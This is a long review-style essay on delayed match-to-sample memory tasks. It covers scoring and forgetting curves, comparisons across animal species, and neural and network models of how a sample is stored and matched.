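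The subject could also label each stimulus "light" or "dark" and compare the labels. It would then be right whenever both labels were right or both were wrong. To be right on 85% of trials, it has to label about 92% of the stimuli correctly, which gives a d' of about 2.8. The same 100 responses can therefore give a d' of 2.1, 2.8 or 3.5, depending on how the scorer thinks the subject made its decision. The d' values from two experiments are comparable only if both used the same formula. Readers can recalculate d' if a paper also reports hit and false-alarm rates.

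### Separating the rule from the memory

To separate an animal's forgetting from its grasp of the rule, researchers test it at several delays and fit a curve, known as a forgetting function. For a choice between two options, a convenient one is

p(t) = 0.5 + (p0 − 0.5) exp(−kt)

where p(t) is accuracy after a delay of t seconds, p0 is accuracy with no delay, and k is the rate of decline. Accuracy starts at p0 and falls towards 50%, which is chance. (With four options, 0.25 would replace 0.5.) If p0 is 0.95 and k is 0.1 per second, accuracy at ten seconds is 0.5 + 0.45 × 0.37, or about 67%. An animal that had half-learned the rule and forgot nothing might also score 67% at ten seconds, but it would score 67% at every other delay too.

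The half-life, ln 2 / k, is the time in which accuracy falls halfway from p0 to chance. The table compares the first animal, whose half-life is about seven seconds, with an invented one that knows the rule less well but forgets more slowly:

| Delay | p0 = 95%, k = 0.1 | p0 = 75%, k = 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 95% | 75% |
| 5 s | 77% | 73% |
| 10 s | 67% | 70% |
| 30 s | 52% | 64% |

An experimenter who tested these animals only at a five-second delay would rank them in the opposite order from one who tested only at thirty seconds. Counting the points lost is also a poor way to compare forgetting. If two animals forget at the same rate, with k at 0.1, the one that starts at 95% loses 28 points in ten seconds and the one that starts at 75% loses 16.

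Real data can follow this curve quite closely. In *A Method to Train Marmosets in Visual Working Memory Task*, six marmosets (small South American monkeys) had median scores of 81.7% after a delay of half a second, 67.9% after eight seconds and 60.8% after sixteen. Their margin above chance shrank by 44% between the first two delays and by 40% between the last two, close to the constant proportion the formula predicts.

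The score at zero delay and the rate of decline seem to measure different things. Flaim and Blaisdell trained pigeons without a delay until they scored 80% correct in two sessions in a row, then gave them 30 sessions with delays of zero to eight seconds. Better zero-delay scores were only weakly correlated with shallower declines (0.27 midway through training and 0.36 at the end, neither statistically reliable with 18 birds). The younger birds' zero-delay scores were still rising in the second half of training, so they had not finished learning the rule when they reached 80%.

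Telling which of the two has changed can be harder than it looks from the formula. In *Early-life medial pulvinar disruption drives schizophrenia-relevant prefrontal inhibitory and cognitive deficits*, Scott, Fin and colleagues (2026) damaged part of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, in infant marmosets. They tested three of these animals as adults and compared them with four undamaged ones. The damaged animals did worse overall. In the main statistical analysis, there was no reliable sign that their accuracy fell more steeply with delay, so Scott and colleagues conclude that the lesion did not affect how well the animals maintained the memory.

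The curves fitted to individual animals suggest faster forgetting instead. The damaged animals' half-lives were about six seconds shorter (95% interval 2.7 to 9.4). Their zero-delay scores were about 7.5 points lower, but the data are also consistent with no drop. The two analyses can disagree because the main model used the logarithm of the delay and the odds of a correct choice, and equal slopes on those scales need not mean equal values of k. Whether the damage sped up forgetting seems to be an open question, since there were only three damaged animals.

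### Twenty-five species on one curve

*Animal memory* (Lind, Enquist and Ghirlanda, 2015) applied this approach to more than 90 published sets of DMS data from 25 species of mammals, birds and bees. For each set, it estimated the best performance possible with no delay and the rate at which performance fell as the delay grew.

Lind and colleagues found little evidence that zero-delay performance differs between species. At longer delays, pigeons did worse than mammals, but pigeons are the only bird that researchers have studied extensively, so other birds may do as well as mammals. Neither monkeys nor apes stood out, and Lind called it "a bit surprising that apes do not remember better than rats" in an announcement from Stockholm University. Memory spans ranged from a few seconds to several minutes. Extensive training might lengthen them, although Lind and colleagues caution that the data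 on training have other explanations.

*Constructing functional models from biophysically-detailed neurons*, a modelling paper, gives the fitted values. Species' median scores at zero delay ranged from 58% for chickadees to 99.5% for rats, with an overall median of 93%. Half-lives ranged from 2.4 seconds for bees to 71 seconds for dogs, with an overall median of 27 seconds. The half-life for pigeons was about 10 seconds. An animal with the overall median score and half-life would be right about 59% of the time after a one-minute delay.

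The modellers also fitted a forgetting curve to ten simulated networks that had to remember one of eight locations. The median half-life was 8.6 seconds, which they describe as similar to a pigeon's. But their curve for the networks falls towards zero rather than towards chance. The half-life would be nearer seven seconds if it were measured the way the animals' half-lives were.

Humans are the exception. Lind, Vinken and colleagues (2023), in *A test of memory for stimulus sequences in great apes*, write that people easily reach error-free performance with delays of 48 hours. They also tested two bonobos, Kanzi and Teco, with a blue and a yellow square:

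| Delay | Kanzi | Teco |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 s | 85% | 88% |
| 2 s | 71% | 72% |
| 5 s | 58% | 57% |
| 10 s | 55% | 53% |

Both apes were reliably above chance at five seconds but not at ten. Memory spans are often stated this way, but the result depends on the number of trials. Kanzi got 58% correct over 464 trials at five seconds, and the same score over 100 trials would not have been reliably above chance.

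### How far to trust the comparison

The bonobos' scores imply half-lives of roughly two to three seconds, about the same as the bees' and far shorter than the dogs'. A bonobo's memory is unlikely to be that much worse than a dog's. A thirtyfold range of half-lives also seems inconsistent with the conclusion that species hardly differ. The modelling paper notes that results vary a great deal between experiments on the same species, which probably explains both discrepancies and makes it hard to attribute the variation between species to the species themselves.

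Some of that variation comes from the stimuli. The bonobos saw the same two squares on every trial, and a small set of stimuli makes the task harder, as it did for Basile's monkeys. A species usually tested with two colours will seem to forget faster than one tested with many photographs, even if its memory is just as good.

Experimenters commonly train animals to about 80% correct before adding delays, so slow learners get more practice, and animals that never reach that criterion may be missing from the data. This can make zero-delay scores more alike, so similar scores don't show that different species find the rule equally easy.

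Motivation and attention also affect scores. In *Neural Correlates of Executive Control in the Avian Brain*, pigeons chose correctly 78.5% of the time after a tone that signaled an upcoming test. After a tone that usually meant no test, they scored 43.8%, which was no different from chance. The second tone also meant no food, like the first forget signals that Zentall describes, so the lower score could reflect poorer memory or lower motivation. In either case, the score depended heavily on what the bird expected.

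Sehner, Mobili and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem with the delayed-response task in *Common marmosets (Callithrix jacchus) excel in a one-trial spatial memory test*. In this related test, an animal watches someone hide food under a cup and has to choose that cup after a wait. With two cups, a monkey that pays no attention still gets food half the time. Marmosets and squirrel monkeys did poorly on this version, and no worse after long waits than after short ones. With nine cups, they did better, and their scores fell with the delay, as one would expect.

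Giving different species the same test would be fairer. *The evolution of primate short-term memory (2022)* did this with 421 primates of 41 species on a delayed-response task, and confirmed that longer delays lower performance across species. According to Sehner and colleagues, monkeys generally do worse on this kind of task than great apes, though some researchers think it measures attention more than memory. *Parallel patterns of age-related working memory impairment in marmosets and macaques* tested both species on remembering a growing list of stimuli. They did about equally well with delays of two seconds, but the marmosets were clearly worse at six, ten and fourteen seconds. The pooled DMS data could easily have missed this difference in how well the two species' memory holds up over time.

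Hahn and Rose describe an experiment in which rhesus monkeys and two children too young to talk did DMS with objects. The children and the monkeys scored almost the same at delays of 5, 10 and 15 seconds, but the children learned the task in far fewer trials. Unlike these children, adults can name the sample and repeat the name to themselves, and an experimenter can explain the task to them, which may account for some of the human advantage. With only two children and delays of at most 15 seconds, the experiment can't show how much of the 48-hour performance depends on language, but it is a reason not to treat "human memory" as one thing.

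#### Animals that remember for months

Some animals remember for much longer in other settings. Food-hoarding birds, for example, find their hidden stores months later. To explain this, Lind and colleagues propose in their meta-analysis that animals have a general memory that holds almost anything for a short time, and specialised memories that hold particular kinds of important information, such as the location of food, for a long time. The chickadees fit this explanation well, since they hide food in the wild but had the lowest zero-delay scores in the meta-analysis.

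Sehner and colleagues' marmosets are a harder case. Sixteen of them explored an enclosure with three new objects, one of which held food, and returned 24 hours later. Over ten sessions the number of objects grew to 30, and none of the old ones held food again. The marmosets did well after a single visit, but poorly on a delayed-response task with waits of up to 30 seconds. Sehner and colleagues also cite an experiment in which chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans looking for hidden food got worse as the delay grew from two minutes to four hours, but did as well after 24 hours as after two minutes. A curve that only falls cannot describe this result, which suggests that the apes had kept the information even when they could not use it.

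No result could count against the theory if every long-lasting memory, including these memories for food, counted as specialised. The foraging tests also differ from DMS in other ways. The animal can explore for several minutes, sees objects that differ in both appearance and place, and has a reason to remember them the next day. In DMS, a pigeon should forget the sample once the trial is over. The DMS results are good evidence that animals quickly lose track of an arbitrary stimulus that matters for one trial, but not that they cannot remember such a stimulus for longer.

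### What the rule costs to learn

Experimenters can train most animals to score well at zero delay, so the number of trials this takes is often more informative than the score. The bonobos needed 1,691 and 1,701 trials to learn to match with the sample in view, then 120 and 198 more when it disappeared before the choice. The criterion of 16 correct out of the last 20 trials was lenient. An animal that guessed would meet it in about one of every 170 blocks of 20 trials, and would have many chances to do so over 1,700 trials. But the apes later scored 85% and 88% over hundreds of zero-delay trials, which leaves no doubt that they had learned.

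Results from fish vary widely. *Visual Discrimination Task in Guppies Using a Simultaneous Matching-to-Sample Procedure* (Gjinaj, Dadda and Miletto Petrazzini, 2025) summarises earlier work and adds three new experiments. The sample stayed in view in the fish experiments in the table, so they tested the matching rule but not memory.

| Animal | Stimuli | Trials | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
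| Pigeons | 2 pictures | about 1,200 | reached criterion |
| Pigeons | 152 pictures | about 27,000 | reached criterion |
| Goldfish | 3 coloured lights | 8,400 | 75% correct |
| Zebrafish | 2 colours | up to 150 | learned |
| Malawi cichlids | 2 shapes | 400 | did not learn |
| Archerfish | 3 shapes | 400 | did not learn |
| Cleaner fish | 400 shapes, each used once | 200 | above chance |
| Guppies | 2 colours | 240 | 57% correct |
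| Guppies | 2 shapes | 240 | 58% correct |
| Guppies | 12 shapes | 240 | 62% correct |

The table can't be used to rank the species, because the criterion for "learned" differs between rows. None of the guppies would have met the bonobos' criterion on their overall scores. The best fish averaged 69.6%, and 20 of the 30 were individually above chance. Another 17 stopped responding before the end of training, so the averages describe the more persistent fish.

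It is also unclear how much the guppies learned. The group with two shapes scored above chance in the first five days but did not reliably improve over the next fifteen, and only the group with twelve shapes improved. Fish that were already slightly attracted to whatever matched the sample would also score above chance without improving, so Gjinaj and colleagues' results are better evidence that guppies can detect a match than that training taught them to.

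### Testing the rule with new stimuli

To tell whether an animal learned to match or memorised an answer for each sample, the experimenter needs a transfer test as well as trial counts. This test uses stimuli that the animal has never seen in the task. An animal that only memorised answers should do no better than chance, while one that learned a general rule should do about as well as before. The first few trials matter most, and leaving them unrewarded stops the animal from learning new answers during the test.

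According to Gjinaj and colleagues, Wright and colleagues tested this with two of the pigeon groups in the table. One group trained with two pictures, an apple and a duck, and the other with 152. The second group took more than twenty times as long to learn, but only those birds could match new pictures. Memorising the right response to each display is apparently easier than learning the rule when there are two pictures, but not when there are 152. Researchers have found similar effects of set size in rhesus monkeys, capuchin monkeys, magpies and nutcrackers.

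The large-set birds also had about 26,000 more trials, so practice could explain some of the difference. Practice with particular pictures can't explain it, because each picture in the large set appeared only once a day, while the small-set birds saw both of theirs on every trial. A group trained for 27,000 trials with two pictures would separate the effect of variety from the effect of the amount of training.

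Neither the guppies nor the cleaner fish had a transfer test, but every shape the cleaner fish saw was new, so they could not have succeeded by memorising pairs. Gjinaj and colleagues are cautious about both species, and suggest that the fish may have relied on visual features that the stimuli shared.

#### Honeybees

Surprisingly, even honeybees can apply a matching rule to new stimuli. *Learning of sameness/difference relationships by honey bees* (Giurfa, 2021) reviews experiments that Giurfa and his colleagues published in 2001. A bee flew past a sample at the entrance of a Y-shaped maze and then chose between two arms, each marked with a stimulus. The arm that matched the sample led to sugar water. One group trained with blue and yellow, and another with vertical and horizontal stripes. After 60 trials, the groups swapped stimuli, and both still chose the match. Other bees learned to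 choose the stimulus that differed from the sample, and they also transferred the rule. *Small Brains, Smart Minds* (Srinivasan and Zhang, 2003), by two of the original experimenters, adds that bees trained to match smells could immediately match colours. The bees averaged around 75% correct with both old and new stimuli.

Some critics suggested that the bees were loyal to one kind of flower, as foraging bees tend to be. Giurfa has two good answers. This loyalty depends on finding food at the flower, and the sample in the maze never had any. Loyalty also couldn't explain the bees that learned to choose what was different. He concludes that the bees use concepts of sameness and difference.

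A simulated bee brain suggests that something much simpler would be enough. *Abstract concept learning in a simple neural network* (Cope, Vasilaki and colleagues, 2018) bases its model on certain cells in a bee's brain that respond up to 50% less to a stimulus the bee has just encountered. After the sample, the matching arm therefore causes less total activity than the other arm. In the model, another group of cells adds up this activity and fires only when the total is high, which happens only for the non-matching stimulus. These cells can stop the bee from entering the arm. Their effect strengthens when entering a non-matching arm brings no food, so the model learns to match, and weakens when entering one brings food, so the model learns to choose the stimulus that differs from the sample.

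These cells respond to the total and not to any particular colour or pattern, so the rule works immediately for new stimuli. The model reproduced the real bees' learning and transfer. It contains a memory of the sample and a learned response to novelty, and whether these amount to a concept of sameness depends largely on how the concept is defined. *Are There Differences in "Intelligence" Between Nonhuman Species?* raises the same doubt about animals in general, since associative learning might explain the transfer without any matching concept.

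The model predicts that bees rewarded for entering the maze before training starts will at first prefer the non-matching stimulus. Cope and colleagues see signs of this in the 2001 data, but Giurfa says that the learning curves for some of these tasks start at chance.

Not every bee transfers the rule. In *Learned Use of Picture Cues by Bumblebees (Bombus impatiens)*, bumblebees learned to use a picture to choose the matching object, but with new pictures and objects, only two out of eight chose the match. The sample is tiny, but if bumblebees chose correctly 75% of the time, as honeybees did, a result this poor would occur less than 1% of the time. The bumblebees' task was harder in one respect, because they had to match a picture to an object rather than match two similar stimuli.

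Honeybees trained with two colours could transfer to new stimuli, but pigeons trained with two pictures could not. The layout of the task may partly explain this odd difference. A pigeon that sees the sample and both options together can memorise the whole display, but a bee has already passed the sample when the options come into view. If the bee's brain automatically responds less to what it has just seen, the weaker response can signal "same" for any stimulus from the first trial, and the bee may learn to use that signal before it learns anything about blue or yellow.

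## How brains and networks hold the sample and detect a match

In Cope and colleagues' model of the bee brain, certain cells respond less to whatever the bee has just seen, and this reduced response both stores the sample and detects the match. Monkeys and networks that pass ABBA trials must do more than notice repetition, because in these trials a distractor repeats before the sample returns. Researchers have looked separately for what carries the sample through the delay and what compares it with the test stimulus.

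### Storage in persistent firing

The oldest proposal is that cells that respond to the sample keep firing after it disappears, like a unit that stays on by exciting itself. If so, some cells should fire at a different rate after a red sample than after a green one, and the difference should last throughout the delay. Fuster and Jervey (1981) found such cells in the inferior temporal cortex of monkeys that had to remember colours. This region, low on the side of the brain, processes what objects look like.

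A memory of the sample also has to survive whatever the animal sees during the delay. When Miller and colleagues recorded from inferior temporal cortex, the difference in firing between samples disappeared as soon as the first test picture appeared. They then recorded from 145 cells in the prefrontal cortex of two monkeys, and 82 of them (56%) fired faster during the delays than before the trial, averaging 16 spikes per second instead of 12.

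A firing rate that depends on the sample is better evidence of memory than faster firing alone, which could simply mean that the monkey was alert. In 40 of the cells (28%), the rate depended on the sample. The true share is probably higher, because the experimenters tried only six pictures on each cell. These 40 cells fired about 48% faster after the sample that excited them most than after the one that excited them least. Each test picture disrupted this difference, but it returned in the next blank interval. The difference also remained when the experimenters used only the second delay to choose the best and worst samples, so they had probably not just picked out chance peaks.

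The cells don't fit the proposal perfectly, because many fired little or no more than usual in the delay right after the sample and became active only later in the trial. Something else must have held the picture in memory until then, either other cells or a change that doesn't show up as firing.

### Storage in a sequence of states

A population of cells can also hold the sample without any single cell staying active. After a red sample, one group of cells might fire briefly, then a second group, then a third, while a green sample sets off a different series. Researchers can then identify the sample from which series is running, and estimate the time since the sample from how far the series has progressed. Steady firing carries much less information about time, so *Delay activity dynamics* (2018) proposes decoding elapsed time from recorded activity to distinguish between models of storage,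 and applies this method to recordings from four experiments on monkeys.

Zhou, Seay and colleagues (2023), in *Multiplexing working memory and time in the trajectories of neural networks*, tested whether subjects store time along with the sample. Twenty-seven people did DMS with two shapes. One shape usually came before a 1-second delay and the other before a 2.2-second delay, but the experimenters swapped the delays on 20% of trials. The correct answer did not depend on the delay, yet participants were slower and less accurate after a swap. In a repeat with 39 people, participants were again slower after a swap, but there was no overall drop in accuracy.

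The experimenters then trained recurrent networks of 256 units. Networks that only had to match mostly settled into constant activity during the delay, as the persistent-firing account predicts. Networks that also had to anticipate when the test would come gradually moved from steady activity to slow ramps and then to sequences during training. Their matching accuracy peaked very early in this process, so the same network could be equally accurate at two stages of training while storing the sample in quite different ways.

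The division isn't strict. Some networks trained only to match still developed sequences, and Zhou and colleagues could decode a fair amount about elapsed time even from activity that looked steady. Being able to decode time is therefore weak evidence for a sequence unless the decoding is much more accurate than steady activity would allow.

Chaisangmongkon, Swaminathan and colleagues (2017) found that the activity of networks trained on delayed match-to-category moved between stable and slowly changing states along reliable paths, and closely resembled recordings from the monkey's parietal and prefrontal cortex. *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (2021) reports four distinct mechanisms among thousands of networks trained on a single working-memory task. These networks gradually forgot the stimuli, unlike a network that holds each memory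 in a stable state.

#### Two ways to produce the same sequence

*Dynamical phases of short-term memory mechanisms in RNNs* (Kurtkaya, Dinc and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiment of this kind, with more than 35,000 networks. The networks did simpler tasks than DMS. Most did delayed cue discrimination, in which the network sees one of two cues and, after a delay, must respond in that cue's output channel. Unlike in DMS, no second stimulus follows, so the network has nothing to compare and can settle on its response as soon as it sees the cue. Smaller models did an even simpler task, delayed activation, in which the network starts in a set state, gives no output for a fixed time and then responds.

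In the smaller models, Kurtkaya and colleagues found two mechanisms that produced sequences. One uses a region of slow points, where activity changes so little from moment to moment that the network takes the whole delay to drift through. The other is a limit cycle, a closed loop of states that the network goes round again and again. They illustrate the loop with

x(t) = sin(2πrt)

where r is the number of turns per second and the network responds whenever x is below zero. The sine is positive for the first half-turn, which lasts 1/(2r) seconds. For a delay of 0.1 seconds, the network must therefore learn r = 1/(2 × 0.1) = 5 turns per second. If nothing stops it, it gives its response for 0.1 seconds, falls silent for 0.1 seconds and then responds again.

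The two mechanisms look alike during the trial, but afterwards a network with slow points settles into a constant state, while one with a limit cycle replays its sequence. Longer delays made limit cycles more common in the large experiment, as did higher learning rates in the smaller models (the learning rate sets how far each training step changes the weights). When networks also had to return their output to zero after responding, those that learned the task used limit cycles. In the smaller models, a period of 30 milliseconds after the response was enough to favour limit cycles, presumably because a limit cycle switches the output off without an extra mechanism.

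Longer delays were also harder to learn. The highest learning rate at which training still worked was roughly proportional to the delay raised to the power −2.4, so doubling the delay required reducing the rate to about a fifth.

DMS networks may not divide in the same way, since they must also keep the sample in a form they can compare with a later stimulus. But the result is a good reason to report seemingly minor details of a DMS task, such as whether the trial ends at the response. Kurtkaya and colleagues suggest the same caution in comparing trained networks with animal brains.

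### Storage in synapses

A sample could also survive the delay with hardly any activity at all. When a nerve cell fires, it changes its own synapses (the junctions through which it acts on other cells) for up to a few seconds. Firing uses up some of the chemical transmitter at the synapse, which weakens the next signal, and raises the probability of releasing what is left, which strengthens it. In a common model, the strength of the synapse is proportional to the product of the two:

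strength = available transmitter × release probability

For example, suppose a synapse starts with all its transmitter and a release probability of 0.2, giving it a strength of 0.2. A burst of firing uses up a tenth of the transmitter and raises the probability to 0.6. The strength becomes 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54, so until the change fades, the cell's next spike has almost three times its usual effect. A synapse becomes weaker instead if the loss of transmitter outweighs the rise in probability.

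If the red and green samples make different sets of cells fire, they alter different synapses. The cells can then go quiet. An experimenter who recorded only their firing late in the delay could not tell which sample the subject had seen, but the subject would still answer correctly because the altered synapses would change the response to the test stimulus.

In *Circuit mechanisms for the maintenance and manipulation of information in working memory* (2019), Masse, Yang and colleagues set out this account using trained networks. The numbers here come from their 2018 preprint. Each network had 100 recurrent units with synapses of this kind, and a penalty during training discouraged high activity. The stimuli were patterns of dots moving in one of eight directions. In DMS, the sample lasted half a second and the delay one second.

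To find out where the networks kept the sample, Masse and colleagues trained some classifiers to identify its direction from the units' activity and others to identify it from the synaptic strengths. Chance accuracy was one in eight. The classifiers that used synaptic strengths were right every time throughout the delay in all 20 networks. Accuracy for those that used activity had dropped below 40% in every network by the end of the delay, and was close to chance in 15 of them.

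A classifier can find information that the network never uses, so Masse and colleagues also shuffled either the networks' activity or their synaptic strengths between trials, just before the test stimulus. In 15 networks, the classifier had identified the sample from activity at near-chance accuracy, so a recording of activity would not have revealed what they were remembering. Shuffling activity made no reliable difference in 14 of these, while shuffling synaptic strengths reduced their answers to guessing. Setting all activity to zero for the last tenth of a second of the delay also had little effect on performance.

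The silent method still worked in some networks with delays of 1.5 and 2 seconds, but in none at 2.5 seconds, when the synaptic changes had faded too far. The penalty on activity probably also encouraged networks to use this method. The experiment is strong evidence that a network can do DMS this way, but weaker evidence that a brain would.

#### When the sample has to change

The result changed when the task required networks to transform the sample as well as remember it. In one version, the correct test direction was 90° clockwise from the sample. All 20 networks now relied on both activity and synapses, and shuffling either lowered their accuracy. The networks had learned input weights that applied the rotation while the sample was still visible, so the synapses did not perform it.

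Masse and colleagues prevented that solution by showing a cue midway through the delay that indicated whether to match the sample itself or its rotated version. No network could do this task without some neural activity encoding the sample during the delay, even on trials where the cue called for ordinary matching.

The networks' activity also held the sample for longer in the ABBA task, where distractors could repeat. Classifiers working from activity stayed above chance in all three delays in 19 networks, whereas in the task without repeated distractors they had fallen to chance by the third delay in 18 of the 20. In both tasks the synapses stored the first test stimulus as well as the sample, so an ABBA network needs a way to tell which was which. The ABBA networks stored the two in different formats. The similarity between the synapses' responses to sample and test directions, scored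 so that 1 means identical, was 0.92 without repeated distractors and 0.23 with them. Silencing certain inhibitory units just before the first test stimulus raised the score to 0.52 and lowered accuracy, which suggests that the activity of these units helped to keep the formats different.

Miller and colleagues' two monkeys differed in a similar way. In the monkey that did ABBA trials, firing during the delay depended on the sample in 34% of the prefrontal cells, compared with 15% in the monkey that did only standard trials. Only one monkey did each task, so the difference could come from the animals rather than the tasks, but it is what one would expect from the networks.

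Masse and colleagues found more persistent activity in tasks where the stored form of the sample differed more from the original response to it (a correlation of 0.79). They conclude that synapses alone can maintain a sample but can't manipulate it. The penalty discouraged activity in every network, so the activity that remained was probably useful. But these networks had 100 units and one kind of synaptic change, and another design might manipulate the sample without persistent activity. *Neural population dynamics of computing with synaptic modulations*, for example, studies networks that have no recurrent connections and process information over time entirely through changes in their synapses.

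Kozachkov and colleagues (2022) trained networks with and without short-term synaptic change on an object-memory task and compared them with recordings from a monkey doing the same task. According to Neuroscience News' *Holding Information in Mind May Mean Storing It Among Synapses*, the networks with changing synapses were active and quiet at the same times as the monkey's cells. Decoding accuracy dropped during the delay in these networks but stayed unnaturally high in networks that relied on constant firing. The resemblance makes synaptic storage in the monkey more plausible, though nobody measured its synapses.

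### Detecting the match

When the test stimulus appears, some cells respond less to a picture if it matches the sample than if it doesn't, an effect called match suppression. A stronger response to a match is called match enhancement. *Working Memory and Decision Processes in Visual Area V4* reports a cell at an earlier stage of the visual system that fired about 10 spikes per second (15%) more when a picture was the match. The same two pictures were matches in some blocks of trials and non-matches in others, so the pictures themselves can't explain the difference.

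The two effects can appear one after the other. *Neural correlates of short-term memory in primate auditory cortex* describes suppression soon after a matching sound begins, followed by enhancement from about 300 milliseconds. The enhancement was larger and earlier in prefrontal cortex, so the late enhancement in auditory cortex may be feedback from there.

In inferior temporal cortex, Miller and colleagues found some cells that responded less to any repeated picture, including a distractor, and others that responded more only when the picture matched the sample. On an ABBA trial, the suppressed cells would signal a repetition at the second B, where the monkey should not respond. Some researchers therefore argue that monkeys base their decision on enhancement alone, while others think both effects contribute.

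*Inferotemporal cortex multiplexes behaviorally-relevant target match signals and visual representations* reduces the ambiguity by leaving out the sample at the start of each trial, so a monkey looking for a known target has not just seen it. A weighted combination of the cells' responses still carried information about whether a picture was the target. It also reflected the monkeys' mistakes, which makes it more likely that the monkeys use this signal.

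Without such a link to behaviour, a match signal is weak evidence that an animal has learned the task. *Neural correlates of a decision variable before learning* reports that prefrontal cells in monkeys responded differently to matches and non-matches before the animals learned any matching task. The difference was about as large as it was after training. After training, more cells showed the difference, and more carried information about the first stimulus while the second was on the screen. An experimenter who recorded only after training could easily have attributed the whole signal to learning.

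#### A circuit from sample to decision

Engel and Wang (2011), in *Same or different?*, built a model that produces both match effects and turns them into a choice. It works in four steps:

1. The sample activates a working-memory circuit, which keeps it during the delay.
2. This circuit sends excitation to a separate comparison circuit. The excitation is uneven, so that among cells that respond to the same picture, some receive much more of it than others.
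3. The test stimulus excites the comparison circuit too, and the cells there inhibit one another. If the test matches the sample, cells with strong support from memory respond more than they would to a non-match. The extra inhibition makes the cells with little support respond less.
4. Decision cells learn from reward how much weight to give each of these responses, and the most informative ones come to have the most influence.

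To illustrate the third step with invented numbers, suppose two comparison cells each receive a drive of 10 when picture A appears, and one of them receives 4 more when A is also in memory. Every cell is inhibited by a quarter of the total drive to all firing cells.

| In memory | Test picture | Cell with memory support | Cell without it | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | A | 14 − 6 = 8 | 10 − 6 = 4 | 4 |
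| B | A | 10 − 5 = 5 | 10 − 5 = 5 | 0 |

The supported cell shows match enhancement (8 instead of 5) and the other shows match suppression (4 instead of 5). When B is in memory, the extra drive of 4 goes to a cell for picture B, but that cell stays silent because the inhibition is 5. A decision cell that subtracts the suppressed cell's response from the supported cell's response receives 4 for a match and 0 for a non-match. If every picture has a similar pair of cells, the same subtraction works for all of them, and the decision cell does not need a separate habit for each sample.

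The model can also ignore the repeated B in an ABBA trial, because it compares each test with what the working-memory circuit holds, and that circuit still holds A. Engel and Wang predict that both match effects should vary smoothly with how similar the test is to the sample. A detector that only switches between "same" and "different" would not produce such a gradient.

Persistent activity may be enough to produce match effects without a separate comparison circuit. In the model of *Modulation of Network Excitability by Persistent Activity*, it does so by changing how excitable the network is when the next stimulus arrives. This would explain why match effects appear in the same brain regions as persistent firing. Suppression accounts for 80% of the cell-stimulus combinations in this model, because many cells respond to any given picture but only a few keep firing during the delay. Earlier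 recordings in inferior temporal cortex showed roughly equal mixtures of enhancement and suppression, but they are hard to compare with the model because they counted cells rather than cell-stimulus combinations.

### One model with two memories

Shetty and Kreiman (2026), in *Déjà View*, put activity and rapidly changing connections into a single model and tested it on five tasks with photographs of objects:

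- Task 1 is ordinary DMS with a same/different answer.
- Task 2 adds distractor images during the delay, which the model should ignore.
- Task 3 also requires the model to categorise each distractor.
- Task 4 shows a list of images and asks at the end whether any of them repeated.
- Task 5 asks after every image whether it has appeared before on that trial.

Cues tell the model which task it is doing and what role each image has. Its first memory is a list of 64 activities. The second is a 64-by-64 table of associations, F, which links a key, k (the address under which the model files an image), to a value, v (a description of the image). Leaving out decay, each image changes the table by

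F ← F + η(v − Fk)kᵀ

Fk is what the table currently returns for that key, and η sets how far to correct it. If k has length 1 and η is 1, the table will return exactly v the next time the model looks up k. These associations are plastic weights, which change during a trial while the model's trained weights stay fixed.

On Task 1, three trained models averaged 92.5% accuracy with no delay and 94.2% after the longest delay, which was twice as long as any in training. Accuracy did not fall with delay as it does in animals, partly because decay multiplies the whole table by one number. This makes a retrieved value smaller without changing its direction, and the model can use a comparison that depends only on direction.

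Adding images reduced accuracy far more than adding time. On Task 5, accuracy on the last image fell from 92.4% with four images to 67.4% with 64, but was 94.4% when blanks of the same total length replaced the images in between. On Task 4 it fell from 97.9% to 52.1%, almost chance, because the model reported a repetition on 91.7% of the lists that had none. Both tasks also became harder when the extra images came before the one that later repeated, which left the delay before the repeat unchanged. The longest lists were twice the length of any in training, which may explain part of the decline. Performance barely changed across forty short trials in a row.

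#### The familiar distractor

On Task 2, the models accepted every test image that was the sample and rejected almost every new one, for an accuracy above 97%. Shetty and Kreiman then used one of the distractors as the test image. With a single distractor in the delay, the models accepted it every time. With 16 distractors, they accepted the same image on only 8.3% of trials, even though it was shown equally long before the test.

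A model that accepts both the sample and the distractor, and rejects only what is new, is responding to familiarity. Its accuracy would have been 50% if every non-matching test had been that distractor. Training had included trials with one distractor, so the failure was not caused by an unusual test. A monkey makes the same error when it responds to the second B, and an experimenter who used only new images as wrong answers would have missed this error.

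It is unclear why 16 distractors should help. Extra updates may weaken the trace of any one distractor, or the model may rely on its cues about timing and number of images. On Task 3, where the same trained network had to categorise the distractors, it accepted the familiar one on 15.3% of trials, whether there was one distractor or 16. Its errors therefore differed greatly depending on what it had to do with the distractors.

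Another weakness in Task 3 was that the model rarely got a whole trial right when there were many distractors. It categorised about 80% of distractors correctly, but got everything on a trial right only 76.4% of the time with one distractor, 31.9% with eight and 9.7% with 16. Its memory for the sample hardly suffered, so it failed mostly because each extra distractor was another chance to make a categorisation error.

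#### Each memory on its own

Shetty and Kreiman also trained models with only one of the two memories, as well as a Transformer, which keeps a record of every earlier image and can use all of it, and a recurrent network called Gated DeltaNet. The table shows the percentage correct over a wider range of conditions than the results above. A Task 3 trial counted as correct only if every answer in it was right.

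| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both memories | 90.7 | 87.6 | 44.9 | 67.0 | 76.8 |
| Activity only | 91.8 | 91.6 | 43.2 | 63.9 | 64.3 |
| Associations only | 91.6 | 88.3 | 45.6 | 69.3 | 75.9 |
| Transformer | 90.6 | 88.4 | 40.6 | 67.2 | 83.3 |
| Gated DeltaNet | 90.6 | 89.5 | 43.3 | 60.4 | 69.2 |

On Task 1, the five systems score within about one point of each other, so nobody could tell from a DMS score of 91% whether a model held the sample in activity, in associations or in a complete record of the trial. Task 5 separates them better: activity alone scores 12 points lower than both memories together. But the association table has 4,096 entries and the activity list only 64, so the gap could come from capacity rather than the type of memory.

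The associations-only model did better than the full model, which has both memories, on four of the five tasks, though by small margins and with only three trained copies of each. The experimenters trained these models separately, so the scores show what each memory can do alone but not which one the full model uses. Shuffling the full model's activity and its associations between trials, the method Masse and colleagues used, would test this more directly.

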